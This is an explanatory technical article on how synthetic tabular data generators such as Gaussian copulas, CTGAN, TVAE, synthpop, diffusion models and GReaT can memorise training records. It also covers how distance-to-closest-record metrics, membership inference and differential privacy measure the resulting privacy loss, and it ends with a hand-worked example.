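# Memorisation in synthetic tabular data: what nearest-neighbour distance metrics reveal about privacy loss

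## Synthetic tables, memorisation and the meanings of privacy loss

Synthetic tabular data consists of invented rows that imitate a table of real ones. A program called a generator fits a statistical model to the real table, where each row usually describes one person, and then draws new rows from the model. Statistical agencies, hospitals and banks are considering synthetic tables as a way to let outsiders analyse data they cannot share. These tables can be unsafe even though their rows carry no names and are not meant to describe real people, because a generator can reproduce rows of the real table exactly or nearly. Auditors mostly look for such copying by measuring the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest real one, known as the distance to closest record (DCR).

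### A hospital's table

Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues (2026) had to make this judgement about patients of the Charité in Berlin, one of Germany's largest hospitals. *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data* describes their work. They wanted other groups to be able to train models that predict which inpatients will fall, and they started from 931,726 records. Before the data left the hospital, names, exact dates and free text were removed, ages were grouped into ten-year bands, and rare diagnoses were merged into broader groups. The researchers held back 186,346 records for testing, compared nine generators and chose TabDiff. They fitted it to the other 745,380 records and published 745,380 synthetic rows with 44 attributes each. To check privacy, they used distance measures and simulated attacks, and they consulted data protection officers.

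An audit of this kind uses three tables: the training records, to which the generator fits its model; holdout records from the same population, which are not used in fitting; and the synthetic table, which the hospital publishes. In the notation of *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the training table T holds n rows drawn independently from a population distribution p, the generator G estimates p from T, and the synthetic table S holds m rows drawn from G. A perfect generator would recover p without retaining any information about which n people were in T, but a real one has only T to learn from and picks up some information specific to those people.

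The published counts show how hard it is to identify memorisation among rare records. Three of the original records belong to patients aged 10 to 20 who fell, and the synthetic table has two such rows. The counts are consistent with these rows being near copies of a real young patient's record, but also with TabDiff having learned that falls occur in roughly one in a thousand records at that age and produced two accordingly.

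### Memorisation and resemblance

A synthetic row that agrees with a real patient's record on every attribute may do so by coincidence, since rows made of a few coarse attributes often match. *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers* estimates a baseline for coincidence by comparing each real observation with those of all other real people and calculating the match rate. The paper's synthetic rows matched real ones less often than this baseline.

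The row may also repeat a common profile. A hospital treats many women in their eighties who use a walking aid and have not fallen, and any good generator will produce many rows like theirs. One of these women could find a row in the synthetic table that matches her record exactly, and that row would be there even if she had never come to the hospital.

Memorisation is the remaining case, in which the row exists because that patient's record was in the training table. The definition turns on a comparison with a world in which the record was absent, and van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, make it exact. Their leave-one-out score for a record x is

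M(x) = log P(x | T) − log P(x | T without x)

where P(x | T) is the probability of x under a generator trained on T, averaged over the randomness of training. A score of zero means that removing the record changes nothing at that point. A score of 10 means that the record is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable when it is in the training table.

Counting matches can give the wrong answer about privacy loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a common profile has a probability of 1 in 200 per synthetic row, whether or not a particular patient with that profile is in the training table. A release of 745,380 rows will contain about 3,700 copies of the profile, but the score is zero and the patient has lost no privacy. Now suppose an unusual patient's record has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per row with the patient in the training table and 1 in 10 million without. The release will contain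 about 75 copies, a fiftieth as many, but the score is 6.9 because only 0.07 copies would be expected without the patient.

Van den Burg and Williams distinguish memorisation from overfitting, which is a property of the whole model and usually comes from training for too long. Memorisation is local, so a model can generalise well where records are dense and still rely on a single record where they are sparse. In their experiments with image generators, memorisation appeared early in training, and the most memorised records were not always outliers. They also set aside duplicates in the training data. This matters for hospitals because, if a patient has two similar stays on file, removing one leaves the other in place and the score comes out too low. A comparison meant to protect a patient should therefore remove all of that patient's rows.

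Although the score captures the concept well, auditors use other measures too, partly because the score takes so much computation. The exact version requires refitting the generator for every record, and even the paper's faster version, which leaves out a block of records at a time, requires many refits. The score also requires a model that assigns explicit probabilities to rows, which generative adversarial networks such as CTGAN do not. Someone who has only the finished synthetic table cannot compute it.

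### What an outsider could learn

Memorisation is a property of the generator, whereas privacy loss concerns what somebody else can find out, which can mean several things. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), which consulted a panel of privacy experts, uses three kinds of disclosure.

Identity disclosure means correctly attaching a person's identity to a row. It is the classic worry about tables that have only had the names removed, because every row still belongs to a real person. Synthetic rows are not meant to correspond to real people, but a row copied from the real data can. Even then, the harm depends on the rest of the row. If an adversary recognises someone by age, sex and postcode but the diagnosis in that row is fabricated, the adversary learns something false.

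Attribute disclosure means inferring a sensitive value, such as a diagnosis, from attributes the adversary already knows, called quasi-identifiers. Good statistics also permit this inference about people who were never in the data, for example by showing that a certain combination of age and symptoms usually means diabetes. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the adversary's success on members of the training data with success on non-members, and counting the difference only if the guesses about members are also accurate in absolute terms.

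Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, ran this comparison on census data. Their attackers knew every attribute of a person except income, which took one of two values, and used a synthetic table made from 1,000 training records to guess it. On the paper's scale, always guessing the more common value scores 50 and guessing every income correctly scores 100.

| Generator | Score on training people | Score on other people | Gap |
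|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |

The tables made by Synthpop, a statistical synthesiser, and TabDDPM, a diffusion model, are equally revealing about people outside the training data. Only TabDDPM's table is clearly more revealing about the people the model was trained on, and that excess is memorisation. CTGAN's table has almost no such gap, but it hardly helped the attackers guess anybody's income. Researchers disagree about whether the 72 points on people outside the training data are a privacy problem. Golob and colleagues point out that a correct inference harms a person whether or not that person was in the data. Pilgram and colleagues reply, in effect, that penalising such inferences would penalise useful research, and that harm to groups calls for a wider ethical assessment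 than a privacy metric can give. Distance to training records is at most evidence of the gap between what a table reveals about people in the training data and what it reveals about everyone else.

Membership disclosure means finding out that a person's record was in the training data. How much harm this does depends on the dataset. Ward and colleagues give the example of an insurer that tests whether a new applicant's record was used to train a hospital's public synthetic cancer dataset. If it was, the insurer learns that the applicant has had cancer. Membership in the Charité table would reveal much less, only that the person had stayed in a large hospital.

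### Differential privacy

Differential privacy approaches the matter from the other end, by limiting in advance what any output can reveal about one record. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a table and returns an output, here a synthetic table. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two tables D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

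For any outcome, such as "the synthetic table contains a row identical to this patient's", the probability with the patient's record in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so including the record cannot reduce the probability by more than the same factor. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version that adds a constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

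Differential privacy resembles the leave-one-out score because both compare outcomes with and without a record on a logarithmic scale. If a generator's training satisfies the strict inequality for adding or removing a record, no record can have a score above ε. But ε is an upper bound that holds even for the worst record in the worst table, so actual leakage may be far lower. It is also a property of the procedure, so nobody can determine it by examining a finished synthetic table.

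There is no consensus on how small ε must be. Pilgram and colleagues found values from 0.1 to above 18 in practice, and an ε of 18 allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 66 million. Their panel agreed that the publisher should still measure membership and attribute disclosure directly unless ε is close to zero.

### The membership inference game

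The usual way to measure membership disclosure is to stage it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, formulate the attack as a game between a challenger and an adversary, and *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) restates it for synthetic tables:

1. The challenger draws a training table from the population, fits a generator to it and produces a synthetic table.
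2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training table; on tails, a fresh record from the population.
3. The adversary receives the record and the synthetic table, sometimes with further real data from the same population.
4. The adversary guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess is right.

Most adversaries compute a score for the record and answer "member" when the score exceeds a threshold. Closeness to the nearest synthetic row can serve as the score, so a simple attack needs only this distance.

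Played this way, the game measures risk across the whole training table. Measuring one patient's risk requires the version in *Achilles' Heels* (2023), which fixes her record as the target and repeats the game many times. In *The DCR Delusion*, for example, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) train 1,000 test generators, half with the target record and half with another record in its place. This is close to the comparison in the definition of memorisation, but training so many generators takes a lot of computation, so auditors look for methods that need less.

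Two measures of the adversary's success are common in the literature. The AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of members the adversary correctly identifies while mislabelling at most a set share of non-members, such as 0.1%, as members.

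AUC and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can disagree badly. Suppose an attack scores 10 of 1,000 members above all 1,000 non-members, because the generator copied those members' records, and scores everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which looks no better than guessing. Yet the adversary can identify those ten people without any false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing achieves. Another attack could reach the same AUC through a tiny advantage on everyone and identify no one with any confidence. Carlini and colleagues also found the reverse in an attack on an image classifier, which was right 60% of the time overall but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

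The false positive rate has to be low because non-members usually outnumber members. In the preprint of their study, Pilgram and colleagues simulate a training table of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa, which they say has 322,835 young people. An adversary who tested all of them with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly accuse about 3,200, and even if the attack caught every member, three in four accusations would be false. Under differential privacy, the true positive rate for a fixed target can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. At ε = 1, an adversary with a 0.1% false positive rate therefore has at most a 0.27% chance of detecting the target's presence. At ε = 10 and the same false positive rate, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the chance of detection.

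In *A Review of Privacy Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation*, Trudslev, Lissandrini and colleagues (2025) sort 17 metrics into those that simulate an attacker and those that compare the real and synthetic tables directly. Distance to closest record (DCR) belongs to the second group. An auditor can compute it in one pass, without refitting anything or knowing which generator produced the rows. But DCR describes only a single pair of finished tables, whereas memorisation, membership and ε all concern what would have happened without the person's data. This leaves open when closeness shows that the generator leaked something about a person.

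## How copulas, CTGAN, TVAE and newer generators can copy records

A training record can leak into a synthetic table only through what the generator computes from it. In a Gaussian copula, the record contributes one term to some averages and may also set a column's maximum or add a category. A neural network adjusts its weights hundreds or thousands of times in response to the same record. How the record affects the generator determines whether the copy is a whole row, a single rare value such as an unusual diagnosis, or a rare combination of common values.

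### Gaussian copulas

By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution splits into two parts: the distribution of each column on its own, called a marginal, and a copula, which describes how the columns depend on one another. A Gaussian copula takes the dependence from a multivariate normal distribution. Del Gobbo (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, sets out the procedure, which comes to four steps for numerical columns:

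1. Estimate a cumulative distribution function F_j for each column j.
2. Replace each value x with its normal score z = Φ⁻¹(F_j(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An age at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
3. Compute the correlation matrix R of the normal scores.
4. To generate a row, draw a set of scores from a normal distribution with correlation matrix R and turn each score back into a value with x_j = F_j⁻¹(Φ(z_j)).

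A fitted Gaussian copula has few parameters. By default, *GaussianCopulaSynthesizer* in the open-source Synthetic Data Vault (SDV) fits a beta distribution to each column using four numbers: two for the shape, one for the lower end of the range and one for its width. A table with 15 columns therefore needs 60 numbers for the marginals, plus one correlation for each of the 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs of columns, or 165 in all. A training table with 10,000 rows holds 150,000 values, far more than 165 numbers can store.

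A correlation is an average to which each record contributes one term. If two columns in a table of 10,000 rows are uncorrelated, a person with an extreme normal score of 3 on both shifts the correlation by about 3 × 3 / 10,000 = 0.0009. In a table of 100 rows, the same person would shift it by about 0.09, so averaging protects individuals less in smaller tables.

In normal scores, the model's density also has a single smooth peak at the centre rather than a peak at each record, so a synthetic row lands close to a given record only by coincidence. With 15 independent continuous columns, the chance that a synthetic row comes within 0.1 of a given record on every score is at most about 3 in 10¹⁷. With 15 independent, evenly split yes/no columns, however, the chance of exactly matching a given record is 1 in 32,768, so a large release will contain many exact matches by coincidence.

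Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026), in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, argue that simple models of this kind resist overfitting and can protect privacy without added noise. The models' small number of parameters supports this claim for the copying of whole rows. However, Faul and colleagues prefer a more flexible model, the Gaussian mixture copula, which has several peaks instead of one. They used three components on data from 359 patients, which leaves little room for copying. With many more components, one could fit an isolated record closely, and the generator would then produce near copies of it.

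### What single columns reveal

A copula protects rows much better than it protects the values in a single column. By default, SDV keeps synthetic numbers between the real minimum and maximum, and the maximum may belong to one person. If the software enforces the limit by clipping, every draw above the maximum becomes that value. A synthetic table of hospital stays might then show several patients who stayed 412 days, the length of the longest real stay.

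Rare categories leak more directly. Because a copula works on numbers, SDV can give each category an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the category's share of the real rows. If only one of 10,000 patients has a particular diagnosis, its interval has width 0.0001, and a release of 10,000 synthetic rows has about a 63% chance of containing that diagnosis at least once. Without that patient there would be no interval and the chance would be zero, so no finite ε can satisfy the differential privacy inequality. The rest of the synthetic row comes from the correlations and need not resemble the patient, so a distance over all 15 columns may show nothing unusual.

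The choice of marginal also affects whether a copula copies exact values. A beta curve smooths over individual values, but rsdv's *getting started*, the guide to an R package for data synthesis, notes that a copula can also use empirical marginals. The simplest empirical marginal returns only values that occur in the training table, so a salary of €61,237.40 can reappear to the cent in a row that is otherwise unlike the original.

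A kernel density estimate, which SDV offers as an option, lies between these two. It places a small bell curve around every real value, which shifts the synthetic values slightly, but an isolated value still has its own peak in the distribution. The saved model is a bigger problem here than the synthetic table, because SDV's source code stores the column's real values as the distribution's parameters. If the user sets a sample size, it stores simulated values instead, which according to SDV's *copulas.univariate.gaussian_kde module* will "mask the real information". A hospital that shared the fitted generator without setting a sample size could be handing over entire real columns, even if every synthetic table it produced passed an audit.

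According to SDV's *CopulaGANSynthesizer*, CopulaGAN fits the marginals and converts the columns to normal scores, as a copula does, but then trains a CTGAN on the result instead of computing a correlation matrix. It can therefore reveal extremes and rare categories in the same ways as a copula. But the argument from 165 parameters does not apply, because at SDV's default settings the neural network that generates the rows has more than 100,000 weights.

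### CTGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks with opposed objectives. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator, also called the critic, scores rows by how real they look. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables that mix numeric columns with unbalanced categorical ones.

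Before training, CTGAN encodes every row. Numerical columns often have several peaks, so it fits a mixture of normal distributions, called modes, to each one. It assigns each value to a mode, choosing at random in proportion to how well each mode explains the value, and then records the value's position within the mode:

α = (c − η) / (4φ)

where c is the value, η the mean of the mode and φ its standard deviation. Suppose ages cluster around 35 and 78, and the older cluster has a standard deviation of 6. An age of 81 would usually become "older cluster, 0.125". This is mode-specific normalisation. A categorical value becomes a string of zeros with a single one in the slot for its category. The slots come straight from the training table, so CTGAN cannot invent a category, and a category that only one person has gets a slot like any other.

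Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The software picks a categorical column at random and then one of its categories, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. A conditional vector records the choice.
2. It draws a real row that has the chosen category.
3. The generator takes the conditional vector and some random numbers and produces a row, which should have the same category.
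4. The software updates the critic so that real rows score higher than generated ones, then updates the generator so that its rows score higher.

In practice each step handles a batch of several hundred rows. With C for the critic, r for a real row, g for a generated row and v for the conditional vector, the two networks minimise these losses:

critic: mean C(g, v) − mean C(r, v) + λ · mean (‖∇C‖ − 1)²

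generator: −mean C(g, v) + H

Here ∇C is the slope of the critic's score, measured at points between real and generated rows. The penalty, with weight λ, keeps the slope close to 1, so the score changes gradually from one row to the next. The last term, H, is large when the generated row lacks the requested category.

Real rows appear only in the critic's loss in CTGAN. Because the generator never has access to real data, Xu and colleagues expect differential privacy to be easier to achieve with CTGAN than with TVAE. This separation does not itself guarantee privacy. The slope of the critic's score determines which way the generated rows move, so a critic that gives one training row an especially high score will pull generated rows towards it. The critic also compares the generator's output with a finite table rather than with the population. The only output that no critic could tell apart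 from the table is the table's own rows in some order. CTGAN does not reach this solution because its networks have limited capacity, the critic's slope is penalised and training stops.

Later GANs are designed to fit the table more closely. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes CTAB-GAN, which adds loss terms so that the output reproduces complex dependencies between columns. A closer fit makes the synthetic data more useful, but it can also bring the generated records closer to individual rows in the training data.

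CTGAN's critic scores rows in packs of ten. CRCHUM-CITADEL's *Conditional Tabular GAN (CTGAN)* explains that this technique, called packing, addresses mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few rows. Packing discourages this repetition because ten copies of one patient's row would stand out in a pack, but it still allows the generator to copy rows from ten different patients, since every real pack also consists of ten training rows.

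CTGAN is most likely to copy a whole row through its sampling of categories in step 1. This sampling is meant to give the networks enough examples of rare categories, but when a category is very rare, the examples are the same few people repeated. The standard code weights each category by the logarithm of its count plus one. If 9,999 rows in a column have one value and a single row has another, the weights are ln 10,000 = 9.21 and ln 2 = 0.69, so the rare value comes up 7% of the time when the software picks that column. Each time it does, the real example has to be the same person's row.

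If the table has eight categorical columns, that row makes up about 0.9% of all the real rows the critic receives. Over SDV's default 300 epochs, or passes through the data, the critic receives it roughly 26,000 times, compared with 300 if the software sampled every row equally. Nearly all of these occur under a condition that no other row satisfies. The generator can raise its score under that condition by attaching the person's other attributes to the rare value. After training, the code samples categories at their real frequencies, so a release of 10,000 rows would contain about one such row.

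It is less certain whether CTGAN learns the row this well in practice. Golob and colleagues found only a tiny gap for CTGAN in their income experiment, but that gap is an average over many people and could easily hide one person with a unique category. CTGAN may also fit the data badly. On the 359 patients, Faul and colleagues found that its output differed significantly from the real data in every column, and a generator that fits this poorly is unlikely to reproduce many individuals. Merging rare diagnoses, as the Charité researchers did, also removes categories that only one patient has.

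### TVAE

TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks that cooperate. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the row from the code. Xu and colleagues introduced it alongside CTGAN, and it encodes the columns in the same way. It is fitted and used as follows:

1. For each training row x, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every latent number, which together define a distribution q(z | x).
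2. The software draws a code z from this distribution.
3. The decoder turns z into a probability for every category and a normal distribution for every numerical value.
4. The software adjusts both networks to increase the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the row under the model.
5. To generate new rows, the software sets the encoder aside, draws codes from a standard normal distribution p(z), called the prior, and decodes them.

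The evidence lower bound for one row is

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the row, averaged over the codes the encoder might produce for it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of those codes departs from the prior. The loss scores TVAE's decoder directly on how well it reproduces each value in every training row, whereas real rows influence CTGAN's generator only through the critic's score.

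A near copy arises when the encoder reserves a region of codes for one record and the decoder turns every code in that region into the record. Reconstruction is then almost perfect, but the second term adds a penalty, which is about ln 10,000 = 9.2 for a region that takes up one ten-thousandth of the prior's probability. If a patient's attributes follow a broad profile, a shared region might give her row a log-probability only 5 below that of a perfect reconstruction, so the penalty for a private region would exceed the gain. For a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, the shortfall might be 25, and the gain would exceed the penalty.

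When the networks form such a region, about one random code in 10,000 falls into it, so a release of 10,000 rows would contain one near copy on average. The copy's categories would probably match the patient's exactly, but its numbers would differ slightly because the decoder's output includes noise. A smaller region carries a larger penalty in training and is harder to hit. At a penalty of 20, about two draws in a billion land in it. TVAE can therefore reconstruct a record almost perfectly but almost never generate it, so a low reconstruction error on training rows does not prove that the published table contains copies.

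The prior term prevents copying by making codes overlap. If many patients share a region, a code from it could belong to any of them, so the decoder spreads its predictions over them all. At the extreme, the encoder gives every row the same distribution of codes, and the decoder learns hardly anything beyond the separate columns. SDV's version of TVAE favours copying by doubling the weight of the reconstruction error by default, which halves the relative penalty for giving a record its own region. Training also limits copying, because one record in 10,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of the total loss, and the networks may never learn to reproduce it unless training is long or the table is small.

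TVAE does not oversample rare categories, so it would train on the patient with the unique category 300 times in 300 epochs rather than 26,000, and the decoder might never learn to produce that category. But because no other record contains the category, its appearance in the output would reveal that she was in the training table, just as it would with a copula.

### Decision trees

Synthpop, an R package popular with statisticians, usually builds a synthetic table one column at a time with decision trees. It fills the first column by drawing from the real values. For each later column, it uses the real table to fit a tree that predicts the column from the earlier ones. The tree divides the real records into small groups, called leaves, with similar values in that column. Synthpop then passes each unfinished synthetic row down the tree and draws the next value at random from the real values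 in the leaf it reaches. The method can work well on small tables. Del Gobbo describes a comparison on oncology trials in which trees matched the real survival data better than Bayesian networks and CTGAN did.

Unless the user turns on smoothing, every value in synthpop's output is copied from a real record. Copying a whole row takes a series of chance matches, but this is more likely than it seems. A synthetic row that has matched a record so far falls into the same tree leaf as that record, so the record's next value is always among the candidates, along with those of at least four other records by default.

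A synthetic row in a 15-column table might start with a value that only one real record has. If the leaf for each of the other 14 columns holds five different values, the chance of copying that record exactly is 1 in 5¹⁴, or about 1 in 6 billion. However, real columns are usually correlated. If the leaves for 11 of those columns each hold a single value, only three draws are uncertain and the chance rises to 1 in 125. With 10,000 such records, a release of the same size would contain about 80 exact copies. The number of records per leaf therefore matters most where several columns nearly determine the others.

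### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network connects the columns with arrows that never form a loop. The columns with arrows pointing into a given column are its parents, and the joint probability of a row is a product with one factor per column:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = ∏ P(X_i | parents of X_i)

The software first chooses the arrows and then estimates each factor from the training table. To generate a row, it starts with the columns that have no parents and follows the arrows, drawing each value conditional on the values already drawn.

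A single record has the most influence where few others share its parent values. Suppose the parents of diagnosis are age band, sex and postcode, and the training table contains only one woman in her thirties from a certain postcode. If the software estimates probabilities by simple counting, her diagnosis gets a probability of 1, and every synthetic woman in her thirties from that postcode will have it. A neighbour who knows those three facts can find her diagnosis in the synthetic table. The network has copied a rare combination of four values, even though the other columns may come from different people.

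Whole rows are harder to copy because the same thing would have to happen for nearly every column. Limiting the number of parents and adding a small count to every possible value before estimating probabilities both help. Exact numbers are often lost too because, as Del Gobbo notes, many of these networks divide numerical columns into bands. One variant, PrivBayes, satisfies differential privacy by adding random noise while it learns the network.

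### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. TabDiff, the generator used for the Charité table, belongs to this family, as do TabDDPM and TabSyn. TabSyn first converts each row into a list of numbers with a variational autoencoder and runs the diffusion on those codes. The steps are:

1. Take the code z₀ of a training row and add random noise of size σ(t), which gives z_t = z₀ + σ(t)ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution.
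2. Train a network to estimate the score, ∇ log p_t(z_t), which is the direction in which noisy codes become more probable. In practice the network learns to predict the noise that was added.
3. To generate a row, start from pure noise and follow the estimated score in small steps as σ shrinks to zero.
4. Decode the result into categories and numbers.

Every training row enters step 2 directly, at many noise levels. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies to TabSyn a result that Gu and colleagues proved for image generators. The result is that if the network learned the optimal score and the software followed it without error, every generated code would be identical to the code of a training row.

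The reason is that the training objective knows only the n training rows. Once noise is added, their distribution is a mixture of n bell curves, one around each code z_i, and the score of this mixture is

s(z, t) = Σ w_i (z_i − z) / σ²

where the weights w_i add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / 2σ²). The score therefore points from the current position towards a weighted average of the training codes. Take a position at distance 1 from one training code and distance 2 from another. When σ is 2, the nearer code has 59% of the weight and the position moves towards a blend of the two. When σ is 0.5, the nearer code has 99.8%. As σ approaches zero, practically all the weight falls on a single training code, and the process ends there.

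CTGAN and TVAE have much the same problem as diffusion models, so this result does not prove that diffusion models are unusable for private data. Given unlimited capacity, CTGAN and TVAE could also do best on their training objectives by reproducing the training table. For diffusion models, however, the ideal solution has an explicit formula, and networks can get fairly close to it.

In practice, diffusion models also generate rows that are not in the training data, and Fang and colleagues suggest several reasons. The network may have too few parameters to represent the optimal score, or training may stop before reaching it. A network that cannot represent a separate peak for every record has to smooth over neighbouring ones, which lets it generate people who are not in the table. In TabSyn, the decoder also adds randomness, so a copied code need not become a copied row. This protection is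 weaker for tables made mostly of categories, because a small error in a code often leaves the most probable category in every column unchanged, and decoding can then turn a near copy into an exact one.

The copying is also uneven. In *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained TabDDPM on the Adult census table and counted the synthetic copies of each training record. A synthetic row counted as a copy if its nearest training record was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Most records had few or no copies, but a small group had many. Removing the most-copied 10% of records and retraining lowered the share of synthetic rows that were copies from 31.3% to 19.4%, whereas removing a random 10% lowered it only to 26.4%. The test may partly cause this concentration, because synthetic rows near a training record with no close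 neighbours pass it easily.

Newer models change what guides the denoising but not this basic mechanism. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a diffusion model that follows rules about valid rows, such as which levels of education are possible at a given age. A language model proposes the rules from column names and descriptions. The researchers note that the language model never accesses the records, which reduces the risk that it leaks them. But the denoising network still trains on every real row, so a record can enter the model there, as it does in TabSyn.

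### Language models

Some generators treat a table as text. GReaT, the best-known example, turns each row into a sentence such as "Age is 81, Sex is female, Diagnosis is hip fracture", with the columns in random order. It trains an existing language model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. To generate a row, GReaT gives the model a beginning, such as a column name, lets it continue token by token, and converts the finished sentence back into a row.

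The model learns from each record by predicting its tokens. Copying is most likely after a distinctive beginning. If only one training sentence contains "Age is 103", the model can improve its score by learning the rest of that sentence. Because the column order varies, the model learns to complete a record from many subsets of its attributes. Someone with access to the model, and not just to the published table, could therefore enter what they know about a person and have the model fill in the rest.

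Unlike the other generators, language models choose tokens rather than slots taken from the training table, so they can output a category or number that no training record contains. A rare value in their output is therefore weaker evidence that somebody in the training table had it. A long exact number is still suspicious, because the model is unlikely to produce one by chance. If the real table is already public, the model may have been trained on it before the hospital's training began, and could then reproduce a holdout record as readily as a training record.

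## Computing the distance from synthetic to real records

A distance audit works the same way for every generator. The auditor takes the training table and the synthetic table and proceeds in four steps:

1. Encode and scale the columns, so that years, euros and diagnoses share a common scale.
2. Choose a formula that combines the differences between two rows into one distance.
3. Find the nearest and second-nearest training records for each synthetic row.
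4. Summarise the results over the whole synthetic table.

Steps 1 and 2 need judgement, and they can decide which record is nearest and whether a row counts as a copy.

Step 3 is routine but slow. Comparing every synthetic row with every training record in the Charité table would require about 556 billion distance calculations. *DCRBaselineProtection*, a metric in SDV's companion evaluation library, SDMetrics, can reduce the work by randomly sampling both tables. Devic, Gierschendorf and Garson (2026) likewise kept only 15% of the real and synthetic rows in *CTTVAE*. Sampling the real rows hides copies, because in a 15% sample the original of a copied row has only a 15% chance of being included. It is safer to sample only the synthetic rows and compare them with every training record.

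### The metrics

Let d(s, x) be the distance between a synthetic row s and a training record x, and let x₁ and x₂ be the nearest and second-nearest training records to s. For a synthetic table of m rows:

DCR(s) = d(s, x₁)

mean DCR = (1/m) · Σ DCR(s)

NNDR(s) = d(s, x₁) / d(s, x₂)

IMS = (number of synthetic rows identical to a training record) / m

memorisation ratio = (number of synthetic rows with NNDR(s) < 1/3) / m

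Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, tracked twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Seven of them used DCR to assess privacy, five used the identical match share (IMS), and three used the nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR).

IMS is the easiest to explain, but it detects only exact copies. The guide to riskutility, an R package for measuring disclosure risk, makes near copies of the records of 500 invented people by changing each age by at most a year and adding a little noise to each income. The near copies have an IMS of 0, the same as a table generated independently.

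DCR registers near copies, but a small distance may be normal in a crowded part of the table. NNDR adjusts for crowding. A value near 0 means the synthetic row is much closer to one real record than to any other, and a value near 1 means the two nearest real records are about equally close.

The cut-off of one third comes from work on image generators, including *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), and Fang and colleagues describe it as empirical. How often a row that was not copied falls below it depends on the table. Suppose the training records are spread evenly around a new row in q numerical dimensions. Given the distance to the second-nearest record, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside a sphere of that radius, and a sphere with a third of the radius has (1/3)^q of the volume. The probability that the row counts as memorised by chance is therefore about 33%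 in one dimension, 11% in two and 0.4% in five. A memorisation ratio of 10% could arise by chance in a table where two columns determine the rest, but would be strong evidence of copying if five columns varied independently.

If a synthetic row matches two identical training records, both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined. Fang and colleagues write the test as d(s, x₁) < ⅓ · d(s, x₂), so the row does not count as memorised, because zero is not less than zero. This is reasonable when the records belong to two people who share a common profile, but not when they are hospital stays of the same patient.

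### A table worked by hand

Five invented patients make up the training table:

| Training record | Age | Days in hospital | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 2 | asthma |
| B | 40 | 4 | asthma |
| C | 70 | 6 | hip fracture |
| D | 76 | 9 | hip fracture |
| E | 84 | 102 | stroke |

A generator produces three rows:

| Synthetic row | Age | Days in hospital | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 4 | asthma |
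| Y | 76 | 6 | hip fracture |
| Z | 60 | 12 | asthma |

Gower's distance is a common choice for tables with both numerical and categorical columns, and SDMetrics uses the same formula. For a numerical column, it divides the difference between the two records' values by the column's range. For a categorical column, it assigns 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. The distance between the records is the average of these results over all columns.

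Here the ages span 50 years and the stays 100 days. Row Y has the same age and diagnosis as D but a stay three days shorter, so its distance to D is (0 + 3/100 + 0) / 3 = 0.01. It matches C on everything except age, where the difference is six years, so its distance to C is (6/50 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.04. The full set of distances is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.047 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.953 |
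| Y | 0.627 | 0.580 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.707 |
| Z | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.793 |

The DCRs are 0 for X, 0.01 for Y and 0.16 for Z, with a mean of 0.057. The NNDRs are 0, 0.25 (0.01 / 0.04) and 0.77 (0.16 / 0.207). X is a copy of training record B, and Y, at a distance of 0.01, is a near copy of D. Only X is an exact match, so the IMS is 1/3. X and Y both have an NNDR below one third, so the memorisation ratio is 2/3.

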